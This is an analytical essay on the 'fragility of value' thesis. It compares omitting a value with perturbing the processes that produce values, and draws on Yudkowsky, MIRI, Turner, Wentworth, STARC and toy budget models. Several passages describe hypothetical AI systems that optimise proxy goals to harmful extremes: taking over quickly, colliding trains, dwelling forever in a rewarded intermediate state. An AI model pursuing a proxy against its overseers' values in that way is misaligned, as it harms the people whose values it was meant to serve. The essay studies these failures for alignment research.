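# Fragility of value: leaving out a value compared with changing the processes that produce values

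## What does it mean to say that value is fragile?

The fragility of value is the thesis that a future steered by almost the right values could still turn out almost worthless. Its best-known statement is *Value is Fragile* (2009), a blog essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He claimed that any future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". A goal system is whatever in an agent determines which outcomes the agent works towards. Yudkowsky was thinking mainly of future AI, but one can also ask whether the thesis holds for a future steered by a government, a line of descendants or an alien species.

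Yudkowsky wrote that human value has more than one dimension whose loss, alone, would empty the future of value, but he added that not every single loss would do so. His candidates for such dimensions were the dislike of repetition, the wish that feelings of love or discovery correspond to something real, and the valuing of conscious experience. His argument is consistent with the possibility that a future whose inhabitants had lost the taste for spicy food might be slightly worse and still very good.

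He also did not ask that the future look familiar. He imagined a critic calling him provincial for wanting to bind the galaxy to the prejudices of one species, and answered that he would happily accept a civilisation of beings whose pleasures and projects he could not begin to understand. He expected a future cut off from human values to be dull, and his usual example is an agent that wants only paperclips and turns the universe into them. He pointed out that preferring a strange and wonderful future to a dull one is itself a human preference, and that it affects the world only if somebody holds it and acts on it.

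Yudkowsky's headline claim is that a good future requires values inherited from human ones. In his remark about single losses, he treats a few particular values as critical. To get from the remark to the headline claim, he needed a further premise, that values from any other source would very probably miss at least one of the critical ones. He did believe this. For instance, he thought the vast majority of possible goal-directed minds would lack the human dislike of repetition. Even a modest number of critical values can make a miss likely. If a source supplied each of ten critical values independently with a probability of 0.9, it would supply all ten only about 35% of the time. Those numbers are invented, and independence is a strong assumption, since several values may well have a single cause and arrive or go missing together.

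In the 2009 essay, Yudkowsky also states his conclusion without the full argument for it. He estimated that the argument was spread across about three quarters of his posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and he asked readers to take those posts as given.

### The working vocabulary

A value function, or utility function, is a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number for how good it is. Real people do not have such tidy rules. In an earlier essay, *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky denied being a consistent maximiser of anything. The idealisation is useful because it gives "slightly wrong values" a definite meaning. One can write down two such rules and ask what happens to the world under each.

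People value some things only for what those things bring about. In Yudkowsky's example, someone presses a button to pull a string, which flips a switch to save a child on a railway track. The button, the string and the switch have instrumental value. The child's life has terminal value, which means it is valued for its own sake, so no further reason is needed to save the child.

Fragility concerns terminal values, because an agent can usually rediscover instrumental ones. An agent that wants the child alive has a reason to find out about switches even if it has never heard of them, but an agent that places no terminal value on the child has no such reason, however clever it is. Yudkowsky used this point to answer the objection that a superintelligence would notice it was pursuing something pointless and correct itself. By the agent's own standard, there is no error to correct. He gave a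 similar answer to the suggestion that any successful mind must dislike repetition. Such a mind needs to explore only while exploring is useful, and can then repeat the best option it has found forever.

Reference values are the values by which we judge an outcome, usually present human values or what those would become on reflection. A proxy is a value function that resembles the reference values but isn't identical to them. How much harm a proxy does depends on optimisation pressure, which is how strongly an agent pushes the world towards the states its value function ranks highest. For example, a hospital manager whose only goal is shorter waiting times might, with little power, hire another receptionist, which helps patients. With unlimited power, she can turn the sickest patients away. Her goal is the same in both cases, but more power gives her ways to shorten waiting times that make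 people's health worse.

Metamorals are the standards by which people judge and revise their morals. Yudkowsky used the word in 2009 without defining it, but the idea is in *The Meaning of Right*, where he argued that what a person means by "right" includes the moral arguments that would sway them if they heard them. His usual example is slavery. People once took it for granted that they should enslave defeated enemies. Their descendants came to condemn the practice, and many now regard the change as the correction of a mistake. An agent that copied the morals of a slave-owning society exactly, but none of its capacity to be argued out of them, would lack that society's metamorals.

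In the same essay, Yudkowsky imagined that somebody slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. He argued that this would not make killing right, because "right" refers to a fixed standard rather than to whatever his brain contains after the pill. If a slightly different history had produced people with different values, those people would presumably have been content with them. If we judge their world by fixed reference values, their contentment does not by itself determine how much that world is worth, though a standard that gives weight to other people's satisfaction might still rate it highly.

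### Complexity is a different property

MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) lists complexity and fragility as separate theses, though writers often mention them together. The complexity thesis is that even idealised human preferences take a lot of information to describe. MIRI expressed this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. The fragility thesis is that a goal system that is 90% right does not secure 90% of the value.

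MIRI illustrated fragility with a telephone number. Someone who dials nine of the ten digits correctly does not reach a person who is 90% similar to the one they wanted. But complexity and fragility don't always go together. A ten-digit number is simple, with only about 33 bits of information, yet it is fragile because one wrong digit makes it useless. The printed directory for a large city is complex, since it is far longer and no short rule would generate its contents. Yet it is robust, because a misprinted digit spoils only one entry, and a directory with 90% of its entries correct is roughly 90% as useful as a perfect one.

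The complexity and fragility theses are therefore each much less alarming alone. If human values were fragile but simple, careful people could write them down and check every line. If they were complex but robust, a rough description would be enough. The difficulty Yudkowsky described arises only when both theses hold, because the description is then too long for anyone to write out with confidence and some of the likely mistakes are ruinous.

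The telephone comparison overstates his case, because every digit of a number is critical but, by his own account, only some human values are. It also obscures a measurement problem, because we can count how many digits a caller dialled correctly but have no agreed unit for counting values. Whether a value function without the dislike of repetition is 99% right or 60% right depends on a distance measure, a rule for how large a change is. Without one, the claim that a small error loses a great deal of value has no definite content.

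MIRI added that getting values right is more like reaching a threshold than making a series of 10% improvements. On this view, nearly everything is lost below a certain level of accuracy, and the remaining errors hardly matter above it. The claim is milder than it may sound, because imperfect values could still be good enough. The threshold view alone does not settle how close humans today are to the threshold.

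### Editing the list and editing the history

Suppose someone had a complete list of what human beings value for its own sake. One question about the content of those values is how much worse the future would be if a powerful agent were given the list with one entry crossed out.

One could also change the history that produced the list instead of changing the list directly. Early humans might have lived in slightly larger groups, a religion might have spread from a different city, or a generation of parents might have brought up their children a little more strictly. How much worse would the future be if it were guided by whatever list resulted?

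These two sensitivities can be called content fragility and process fragility. Content fragility is how much of the future's value is lost when a small change is made directly to the values that steer it. Process fragility is how much is lost when a small change is made to the process that produces those values, such as evolution, upbringing, culture or the training of a machine. In both cases, the specified change is called a perturbation, and the result is judged by the same reference values.

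Value could be fragile to one kind of change and robust to the other. A change in history rarely deletes one value and leaves the rest untouched. It may shift dozens of values slightly, replace one with a near-equivalent, or have no effect because some other pressure restores what it removed. Value could then be fragile to the omission of a single value even though the process that produces values withstands most disturbances. But a small early change might also grow over thousands of generations until the resulting list of values shares little with ours. In that case, even values that tolerate small edits to the list would give no protection, because the resulting edit would be large.

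The two questions are easy to confuse because the complexity of values is usually explained by their origin. The popular introduction *Value is complex and fragile* (2012) says that evolution left people with a thousand separate desires, then warns that leaving out even one that seems trivial can end in disaster. The evolutionary story is a reason to think the list of human values is long and untidy, but it doesn't show how different the list would be if evolution had gone slightly differently.

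Yudkowsky's point about possible minds has a similar limitation. If most possible minds lack some human value, a mind picked at random will probably lack it, but a humanity with a slightly altered past is not a random pick. Most ways of assembling a car's parts produce something that does not drive, but two factories with slightly different plans can both build working cars. MIRI's fragility thesis has an example with the same limitation, an alien species that shares nearly all human values but is much less prone to boredom. The species has a different evolutionary history, but its values are stipulated, so the example leaves open how often a different evolution would produce values like these.

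Yudkowsky's wording, however, covers process as well as content. An heir receives content, but inheriting is a process, and "reliable" describes how well a process works. Elsewhere in the 2009 essay he warned of what follows if the chain of inheritance from human morals breaks. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), he recommended learning and inheriting human values in detail as a basis for further reflection, a procedure whose final output nobody has to know in advance. "Friendly AI" was his name for a self-improving AI that brings about a good outcome. He was concerned with inheritance from present people to whoever or whatever steers the future next. The question about evolution and culture applies the same concern to the earlier links in the chain, which led to us.

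MIRI came closest to answering the two questions separately. Alongside the fragility thesis, it discussed indirect normativity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for having an AI work out what is right by modelling and idealising human judgement, instead of giving it a set of goals. MIRI thought that if two projects both did this correctly, one could still hope for results of about equal expected value even if the researchers in one were 20% nicer and kinder. So although MIRI compared values to a telephone number, it also thought that a good enough process might produce similar results despite a fair amount of variation in the people who start it. But it said in the same document that nobody yet knew how to build such a process, even with unlimited computing power.

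### Why the answers matter

Someone who wants to pass values on can write them down, have the successor learn them, or protect the conditions under which people come to hold them. High content fragility counts heavily against writing them down, because an author who forgets one critical item may lose nearly everything. It counts against learning only if learned values fail in the same way. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, questioned whether they do in *But exactly how complex and fragile*. She observed that the case for fragility rests on a few examples in which somebody writes values down and leaves something out entirely. The case also assumes an AI that takes over quickly and keeps its first values forever. She guessed that values a machine learns from data would still be somewhat off, but would destroy far less than values a person tries to spell out. Her guess is a reason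 to consider what kind of error is made, rather than how large it is.

Protecting the conditions that produce values makes most sense if the process that produces them can withstand small disturbances but a written list of values cannot. A society could then let its children and institutions vary a good deal, as long as whatever restores the critical values keeps working. If the process is fragile, variation itself is dangerous, and a written record may be an attractive way to keep values stable, provided they can survive the errors people make in writing them down.

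The same considerations affect how much we should worry about descendants who differ from us. They will differ, if only through value drift, the change in a population's values over time that nobody chose as an improvement. If the critical values survive ordinary variation in upbringing and culture, remote descendants may be strange in the way Yudkowsky said he would welcome. If they don't, a few thousand years of drift could destroy as much value as a badly specified machine, at least once those descendants have the power to push their own values to extremes. Freezing today's values would stop the drift, but it would also prevent corrections like the one that turned people against slavery.

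## How can the two kinds of fragility be compared?

Readers of Grace's essay argued over whether value is fragile, and in 2021 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner suggested why they had made so little progress. He pointed out that fragility is a measure of sensitivity. Asking whether value is fragile is like asking whether a bridge is sensitive without saying to what, such as wind or rust. Fragility can't be judged high or low until someone specifies what changes, by how much, and how the world then unfolds.

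Turner used "dynamics" to mean how the world unfolds, and his examples show how much the harm from an error in values depends on it. Two agents might have the same flawed description of human values. If one is a maximiser, it takes whichever option it ranks highest. If the other is a quantiliser, it picks at random among, say, the top tenth of its options, so it is less likely to choose the extreme option where the error does most harm. Turner thought that people talked past each other because they assumed different dynamics. Two people can agree exactly on how far an AI's values are from ours, yet one will call value fragile because they expect a single AI to take over quickly and maximise, while the other will disagree because they expect many limited systems, under incentives that stop anything going too wrong.

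Turner also remarked that disturbing the training of a machine that is learning human values differs from editing the value function of a maximiser. This is nearly the distinction between process and content, though he didn't compare the two.

### Distance and dynamics

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, accepted most of this but wanted to keep the dynamics out of the question. He thought fragility was a useful idea because one could study it once and reuse the answer in many scenarios, from a sudden takeover by one machine to slow competition among firms. He therefore proposed asking under which distance measures value is fragile, so that the scenario matters only when choosing the measure. If one AI takes over quickly, the relevant measure probably depends on which things that AI represents as similar. In an economy of AI-run companies, two outcomes might count as close if they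 are equally profitable. Wentworth had already warned that two descriptions of a good future can look nearly the same to a person but be far apart in a machine's representation, and that nobody knows which measure is right.

Turner replied that a perturbation still needs some dynamics before it can reduce value. Wentworth responded by formalizing the problem. An agent with value function u picks the world w that scores highest on u among all the worlds it can reach. If its value function changes to u′, it picks some other world, w′. Value is robust to the change if u(w′) is nearly as high as u(w). The dynamics limit which worlds the agent can reach, and the perturbation changes only the value function.

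Wentworth added a toy model of which changes are costly. Picture the value function as a hill with the best world at its summit. The ground is level at the very top, so the loss from a small move depends on the curvature:

u(best world + d) ≈ u(best world) − ½(k₁d₁² + k₂d₂² + …)

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the distances the world moves in different directions, and each k is how sharply the hill curves downwards in that direction. If the summit is part of a long ridge, you lose little height by walking along the ridge but a lot by stepping off the side. A perturbation therefore causes little loss if it moves the agent's favourite world along the ridge, or if circumstances keep the agent on the ridge whatever it would prefer.

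Wentworth himself said that the model has a very long list of problems. An obvious one is that the approximation holds only near the peak, and an agent that turns the universe into paperclips ends up far from it.

Research on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns to act so as to collect reward, offers some evidence on whether distance and dynamics can be separated. A reward function scores each step the machine takes. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) looked for a good way to measure how different two reward functions are. The obvious measure, the sum of the squared differences between their scores at every step, can be far too large or far too small. Multiplying every reward by a thousand makes the distance between the old and new functions very large but doesn't change how they rank the machine's possible behaviours. If two functions have very small values and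 one is the negative of the other, the distance between them is close to zero, even though they rank those behaviours in opposite orders.

The measure developed by Skalse and colleagues first removes differences between two reward functions that don't affect how the machine ranks courses of action, then puts both functions on the same scale and calculates the distance between them. They proved that a small distance guarantees a small loss even in the worst case, and that a large distance means a large loss is possible. Computing the measure requires information about how the environment responds to the machine's actions. An older measure, EPIC, can be computed without that information, but they proved that it lacks both guarantees under their definition of loss. In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, EPIC's correlation with the actual loss was 0.778, compared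 with 0.856 for a comparable version of their measure. Another older measure, DARD, uses the environment's dynamics but reached only 0.782, so access to the dynamics explains little of that gap.

These proofs support Turner on the main point, because the distance measure had to account for the dynamics in order to track loss. Wentworth's version still holds if each scenario has its own distance measure, but then the answer is less reusable than he hoped.

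The choice of measure can also determine whether "99% right" is reassuring. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a short proof for the favourable case, in which a proxy's score for every available action is within ε of the action's true value. An agent that optimises the proxy then loses at most 2ε compared with taking the best action, because the proxy can score the best action at most ε too low and the chosen action at most ε too high. On a scale of 0 to 100, if the proxy is never more than one point out, the agent loses at most two points.

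Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, measure error differently, as the share of possible worlds on which the proxy and the reference values disagree. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible combined settings. It agrees with people about three of the settings but gives its highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide. With enough optimisation pressure, it will choose the collision. With a million settings, the same mistake would be a disagreement rate of only one in a million, but the agent would still choose the collision. So a proxy that is exactly right in 99% of cases may be more harmful than one that is off by 1% everywhere, which is nearly harmless.

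### From a process to a loss

Content and process fragility become comparable once we write out the whole causal chain:

process settings → values → the world those values bring about → a judgement by the reference values

The settings might be the size of early human groups, the strictness of parents or the data that engineers use to train a machine. A process perturbation changes these settings, while a content perturbation changes the values directly. The chain from the values onwards is the same for both, so we can express the damage from both in the same unit.

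That unit is the share of attainable value that goes missing. Let U be the reference value function. When an agent optimises some altered values v, the content loss is

content loss of v = (U of the best attainable world − U of the world v brings about) ÷ (U of the best attainable world − U of the zero point)

The process loss is the average content loss over all the values that the perturbed process might yield, with each weighted by its probability:

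process loss = sum over v of (probability of v × content loss of v)

If the undisturbed process already falls short of the reference values, the loss that the perturbation causes is the increase over that starting level.

The probabilities matter because a process, like the two car factories, does not pick at random from everything possible. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches the long-term future, points out that hardly any possible genomes code for working wings, yet flight evolved more than once because natural selection favoured it. Cross and colleagues prove that ruinous proxies exist, but note that the probability of getting one depends on a distribution over proxies that their model doesn't supply. They considered giving simpler proxies more weight, but changing the language used to measure simplicity can make the probability of any given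 proxy as high or low as one likes.

#### Where zero lies

The claim that half the value is gone makes sense only on a scale with a meaningful zero point. Celsius lacks one, so 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, set zero at near-term human extinction and the top of the scale at the best feasible future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They use gambles to fix the points in between. A future is worth half as much as the best one if having it for certain would be just as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction.

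Other authors start the scale elsewhere. Cross and colleagues set zero at the worst imaginable outcome in their railway model, and Skalse and colleagues divide losses by the gap between the best and worst achievable results. Suppose the best world scores 100, an empty universe 0 and the worst world −100. A future that scores 10 has lost 90% of attainable value if we measure from the empty universe, but only 45% if we measure from the worst world. With zero at the empty universe, a loss can exceed 100%, because some futures are worse than an empty universe.

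In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe two baselines that could also be used. One is the result of acting with no information about the world or about what people want, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The other is the result of a very capable agent optimising a goal unrelated to human wishes. They expect this to be far worse, since the agent would competently rearrange the world for no good purpose. The second baseline suits the comparison of histories rather well, because a loss of 100% would then mean that a perturbed history had produced values no better for us than arbitrary ones.

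A future could lose a large share of its potential value without being bleak, whatever baseline is used to measure the loss. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value could still be wildly better than the world today, if the best feasible future is good enough. Yudkowsky claimed that the future would contain almost nothing of worth, and a 99.999% loss on this scale would not be enough to establish that.

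### Two goods and a budget

A small example shows how much the two kinds of loss can differ. A society splits a budget of 1 between two goods, a and b, and the true value is √(ab). An even split is best and gives a value of 0.5, while a value of 0 means the world contains nothing of value.

Now leave b out. An agent that cares only about a spends the whole budget on it, so b is zero, the product is zero and the loss is 100%. (The result depends on multiplying the goods. If value were their sum, the agent would have lost nothing.)

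Suppose instead that the agent cares about both goods but weights them 0.6 and 0.4, so that it maximises a^0.6 × b^0.4. It spends 0.6 on a and 0.4 on b. The true value is the square root of 0.24, or about 0.49, and the loss is about 2%. Larger errors in the weights cost more:

| Weight on a | Weight on b | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 20% |
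| 0.9 | 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 80% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

These numbers illustrate Wentworth's hill. Near the best split, the loss estimated from the curvature is about 2d², where d is the distance from half and half. This gives the correct loss of 2% for the 0.6 split, where d is 0.1. For the omission, d is 0.5, and the estimate of 50% is only half the true loss.

Next, suppose that values come from a process, and that a perturbation makes the process drop b with a probability of 5% and otherwise only shifts the weights to 0.6 and 0.4. The process loss is 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 2%, or about 7%. If the probability of dropping b is 60% instead, the process loss is about 61%. These probabilities are invented. Content fragility is the same in both cases, because leaving out b always loses all the value. Process fragility depends mostly on how often the perturbation removes a value instead of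 reweighting it.

Some changes that look like reweighting do as much damage as removing a value. If the agent adds the goods up with the same weights, it maximises 0.6a + 0.4b. A unit of a always scores more than a unit of b, so the agent puts all its resources into a and loses 100%, even though it places some value on b. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a case in which the agent's main goal is fully intact. To reach a state with a large reward, the agent must pass through an unpleasant intermediate state, and after collecting the reward it has a long wait before it can try again. If its reward function gives the intermediate state even a modest positive score, the agent maximises that function by staying there permanently, which is the worst available result under the true reward function. So to judge whether a perturbed process has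 removed a value, we should look at the world that the resulting values bring about, not just check that the value is still on the list.

Turner's dynamics also change the figures. A quantiliser that ignores b and picks at random from the tenth of splits with the most a spends between 90% and 100% of the budget on a. It loses about 59% of the value on average, while the maximiser that ignores b loses all of it.

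### No common unit for the perturbations

We can measure the damage from both kinds of change as the share of value lost, but we have no common unit for comparing the size of the changes themselves, such as removing one value and slightly altering evolution. If removing one value eliminates 100% of value and altering evolution eliminates 7%, value might be less fragile to changes in process, or the change to evolution might have been smaller.

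One could measure both kinds of fragility by how far each change moves the resulting values. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) does something like this for a simple process, in which a machine infers what a person wants from what the person does. It uses a STARC distance, which runs from 0 to 1. At 0, two reward functions rank courses of action in about the same order, at 1 they rank them in about the opposite order, and at 0.5 they are unrelated. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. With such a scale, one can measure how far the inferred values move when the machine's assumptions about the person are somewhat wrong.

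However, this unit hides part of what we want to learn by comparing evolution with omission. It defines the size of a disturbance by how far it moves the resulting values. A robust process may be one in which a large disturbance hardly moves those values, but under this definition the disturbance would count as tiny, so we couldn't tell that the process had withstood a large one.

Another possible unit is the bit. Marklund and colleagues (2026) measure in bits how much a proxy reveals about the true reward function, and show that a designer has to supply at least that many bits to produce the proxy. A perturbation could similarly be measured by how many bits of information about the reference values it destroys. But this measure ignores importance, since the same number of bits could describe a population's taste in spices or whether it values conscious experience at all. It also measures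 values and not histories, so it has the same difficulty with a process that absorbs disturbances.

A more workable approach is to pick a natural reference size for each kind of change and state it. Forethought's *Better Futures* does this to compare avoiding catastrophe with improving the futures in which humanity survives, taking a complete solution to each problem as the reference size. On its illustrative numbers, completely solving the survival problem adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a future that is 10% as good as it could be, which comes to 2% of the value of the best feasible future. For fragility, the natural sizes might be the omissions a careful author would typically make and the typical differences between neighbouring populations. Other sizes could give a different ranking, so a claim that value is more fragile to omissions than to changes in process applies only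 to the particular omissions and changes being compared.

### Judging other histories by our own values

Using people's current values as the reference values creates another difficulty. A world optimised for those values is the best possible by definition, so a change to the past can be harmless or harmful but never an improvement.

People from the other histories could do the same calculation. In the two-good example, those with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would find that our even split loses about 2% of attainable value, much as we found of theirs. The people who care only about a would say that we had wasted half the budget, while we would say that they had lost everything. So a low loss for our own history is no evidence that we were lucky to get the evolution or culture we got. It may still be reasonable to judge by our own values when deciding what we should protect.

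The values people hold now also probably don't form a single value function. Moorhouse and MacAskill list moral outlooks on which the present world is already a catastrophe, for very different reasons. Many religious believers object that most people follow the wrong faith or none, opponents of abortion object to the more than 70 million abortions a year, and cosmopolitans object that millions of children die of easily preventable diseases. The loss from a perturbed history will depend on which of these people judges it. A single average could hide that some of them would prefer the altered history to our own.

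One remedy is to use the values people would hold after reflection as the reference values. Our own history then has a loss too, and a perturbed history could have a smaller one, for instance if people had turned against slavery a thousand years earlier. This removes the built-in advantage for present opinion but may leave a subtler one, because our history shaped the people doing the reflecting, and people with a different history might reach different values. It also makes the loss harder to calculate, because nobody can yet write down the value function that reflection would produce.

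## When does leaving out one valued thing ruin the future?

In the two-good example, leaving out one good destroyed all the value because the formula multiplied the two goods. Yudkowsky offered no formula, but he described three minds, each with nearly all of human value and one part missing, and judged that each would make the future worthless. His judgment is more convincing for some missing parts than for others.

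### One experience, repeated for ever

*Value is Fragile* first describes a mind that lacks only one human value, boredom, which is the desire not to do the same thing over and over. The mind finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach.

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) explains when such a mind would stop exploring. Searching for better methods is very useful early on, but as fewer improvements remain to be found, the agent shifts its resources from searching to repeating the best one it has found. It therefore produces only as much novelty as the search requires. Humans want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, even when it no longer helps them find anything better.

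The definition of sameness matters too. People don't tire of breathing, but they would tire of playing one level of Super Mario Brothers for ever, even if the pixels were a slightly different colour each time. Yudkowsky imagined aliens who find a change of shade novel enough. These aliens value variety, yet most of their civilisation would look to us like one thing repeated. A value can therefore be on the list and still do almost no good if its definition lets an optimiser satisfy it trivially.

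Some readers of the essay suspected that Yudkowsky was describing his own taste. One said that plenty of people happily keep winning in the same way year after year, and another that some players enjoy thousands of rounds of the same racing game. A third replied that these people's lives still change from year to year, and that they would find it unbearable to relive the same experience forever, as if in a video game. Still, the examples suggest that people differ a lot in how much variety they need.

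It is also unclear who suffers from the repetition. A being that replays its best hour without remembering the last replay is never bored. A total utilitarian, who adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, can count each replay as much as the first. One commenter saw no reason not to become "orgasmium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible, once we had met other obligations such as preventing suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill take no side but warn that a future of nearly identical, perfected lives could lose almost all its value if diversity matters morally.

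Yudkowsky's verdict of near-total loss requires replays of an experience to count for almost nothing. If each replay is worth nothing, a future of endless replays has lost practically all its value. But suppose, to use invented numbers, that each replay is worth a tenth of the first experience, and that the first experience is ten times as good as the average one in a varied future. Then the two futures are about equally good. Many people who dislike repetition may not discount replays heavily enough to agree with Yudkowsky.

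### Feelings without their objects

The second mind knows which feelings people most enjoy, but not that those feelings are supposed to be about something real. It feels as though it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without having done any of them.

A suitable brain or program is enough to produce the feeling of discovery or of love. An actual discovery also requires experiments, some of which fail, and an actual lover is a second person with their own wishes. An agent that valued only the feelings would therefore waste any resources it used to pursue real discoveries or love for their own sake. It would still learn some physics and engineering, because it has to build and power itself, but it would stop once further knowledge no longer helped it produce feelings.

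Yudkowsky wrote that such a mind has become its own experience machine. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a tank in which scientists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. He asked whether you would plug in for life, and thought we would have good reason to refuse, because we want to do certain things as well as have the experience of doing them.

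A hedonist, who believes that only conscious experience makes a life go well or badly, would say that the second mind has lost nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare hedonism with two rival accounts of wellbeing. On an objective list account, goods such as knowledge and friendship also count in themselves, and on a preference account, wellbeing is getting what you want. The choice between the three makes little practical difference today, since health, education and money usually help on any of them. But a civilisation that could design its own inhabitants would have to choose. If it filled the universe with blissful "happiness machines" that had no autonomy and never grew, a believer in the objective list could think it had lost almost everything. A hedonist could think it had wasted most of its resources if it pursued real achievement and friendship instead, because it would have treated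 things other than experience, such as truth, as valuable in themselves.

Hedonists have to explain why many people would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. They can say that people worry about malfunctions or are attached to the lives they have. These explanations probably account for some refusals. But someone with no friends or family to leave behind who would still refuse a perfectly reliable machine seems to value something besides experience.

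Even so, that person could value both pleasure and truth, and regard a universe of false bliss as far short of the best future but much better than an empty universe. Yudkowsky's argument for total loss also relies on his first case. He called this future boring and repetitive because the mind's feelings of novelty are false. But an experience machine could run scenarios that really were varied, and then the only remaining objection would be that they weren't true.

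### Nobody there to enjoy it

The third mind has every human value except caring whether anyone has experiences. It makes real and varied discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them.

An optimiser would leave consciousness out if consciousness required extra resources, for example if a conscious researcher needed more computation than an unconscious one to get the same results. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't quite know whether this case was possible. Perhaps any mind capable of original science is conscious because of how it has to process information. If so, the optimiser couldn't leave experience out, however little it valued it, but nothing would ensure that the experiences were pleasant.

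Few people would put much value on a universe without experience. G. E. Moore came fairly close in *Principia Ethica* (1903), where he argued that a beautiful world is better than an ugly one even if nobody ever sees either. But he also thought that unseen beauty has negligible value compared with the enjoyment of beauty. Someone who counts satisfied preferences, whether or not anyone feels the satisfaction, might value such a universe more. People mainly concerned about suffering could prefer it to many inhabited ones, because nobody in it is in pain. On a scale where extinction is zero, an unconscious universe would score about zero, and a future full of miserable people would score lower.

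A future without any experiences seems to me the most convincing of the three cases, provided it is possible. Variety and truth make experiences better, and people can reasonably disagree about how much an experience is worth without them. But on most moral views, if nobody has any experiences, variety and truth have nothing to improve.

### What the argument assumes

Yudkowsky didn't lay out his reasoning as a list of premises, but his cases suggest five:

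1. The missing item has terminal value for us.
2. Nothing else that the agent pursues brings the item about.
3. The item competes for resources with things the agent does want.
4. The agent optimises strongly enough to strip out whatever doesn't serve its goals.
5. Other goods count for little or nothing without the item.

The second premise fails if consciousness comes with intelligence, as discussed above. It also partly fails for novelty, since the agent has to explore for a while. The third premise fails when providing the valued item takes no extra resources. For example, if two designs for a solar collector are equally efficient and one is beautiful, an agent with no interest in beauty might build either.

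*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) includes the fourth premise in its definition of the thesis. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on risks from AI, defines value fragility as the claim that a small difference in values usually makes an important difference to the outcome once an agent optimises hard enough. A weak agent that doesn't value variety still lives in a varied world, because it can't make the world uniform.

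Premises 1 to 4 explain why the item itself disappears. Premise 5 is needed to conclude that everything else becomes worthless too. Yudkowsky stated this conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. In *Value is Fragile* he wrote that the future becomes "null" if one critical dimension is missing. In *In Praise of Boredom* he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and said that without any one of them we lose *most* of the future's expected value. The difference between losing most of the value and losing all of it is large, and which claim is right depends on how the goods combine.

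### Adding and multiplying

Suppose there are ten goods and a fixed budget of 1. Under one rule, the value of the world is the sum of the square roots of the amounts spent on each good:

value = √x₁ + √x₂ + … + √x₁₀

The square roots give each good diminishing returns, so an even split is best. Each of the ten goods gets 0.1 of the budget, and the total value is 10 × √0.1, or about 3.16. An agent that leaves out one good gives each of the other nine a ninth of the budget, and the total value is 9 × √(1/9) = 3, about 5% less.

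Suppose instead that value is the geometric mean, the tenth root of all ten amounts multiplied together. An even split is still best, but if the agent leaves one good out, the product is zero and the loss is 100%. The agent, the budget and the omission are the same as before, so the whole difference comes from premise 5, which is true of the geometric mean but not of the sum.

However, the loss is 100% only if the omitted good gets exactly nothing. If it gets 1% of the budget as a by-product and the other nine goods share the rest equally, each of them gets 11%. Compared with the even split, the omitted good is at a tenth of its former level and the others are each at 1.1 times theirs. The value falls to the tenth root of 0.1 × 1.1⁹, or about 86.5% of the maximum, a loss of about 13.5%. Even a by-product of one millionth of the budget would preserve about a third of the value.

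The third rule in the table below is the product of the ten amounts, without the tenth root. It ranks every way of spending the budget in the same order as the geometric mean, but gives much larger losses.

| Share of the budget that reaches the omitted good | Loss if value is a sum of square roots | Loss if value is the geometric mean | Loss if value is the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the even split) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
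| 1% | 2.4% | 13.5% | 76% |
| One millionth | 5.1% | 65% | 99.997% |
| Nothing | 5.1% | 100% | 100% |

Knowing that goods multiply isn't enough to tell how much value is lost when one good is almost left out. We also need a scale for value, which gambles can set, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's coin tosses between extinction and the best feasible future. For goods that use up resources, the geometric mean looks more sensible than the product. If the whole budget doubles, the geometric mean doubles, but the product of ten goods grows by a factor of 1,024.

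A longer list of goods makes each one less important if their values add up, but it creates more ways to lose everything if they multiply. With a hundred goods under the square-root rule, which is additive, leaving one out reduces total value by about 0.5%. The complexity of human values, which people often cite as a reason to expect fragility, is therefore a reason to expect less of it on an additive view.

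Real values probably mix these rules. Consciousness might act as a switch that multiplies everything else, while knowledge, friendship, beauty and six other goods add up under the square-root rule. Leaving out consciousness would then lose 100% of the value, and leaving out one of the other nine goods would lose about 6%. This fits Yudkowsky's remark that some single losses would ruin the future and others wouldn't. If only a few values work like switches, though, someone trying to avoid ruin could concentrate on those. Theorems about missing attributes cover more general cases than these toy rules.

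### Single flaws in a pleasant future

Each of Yudkowsky's three minds lacks a value that almost every person has. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a future run by ordinary people could also miss most of its potential. They call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best feasible one, and ask how likely humanity, if it survives, is to reach such a future without a serious, coordinated effort to work out what would be best and bring it about.

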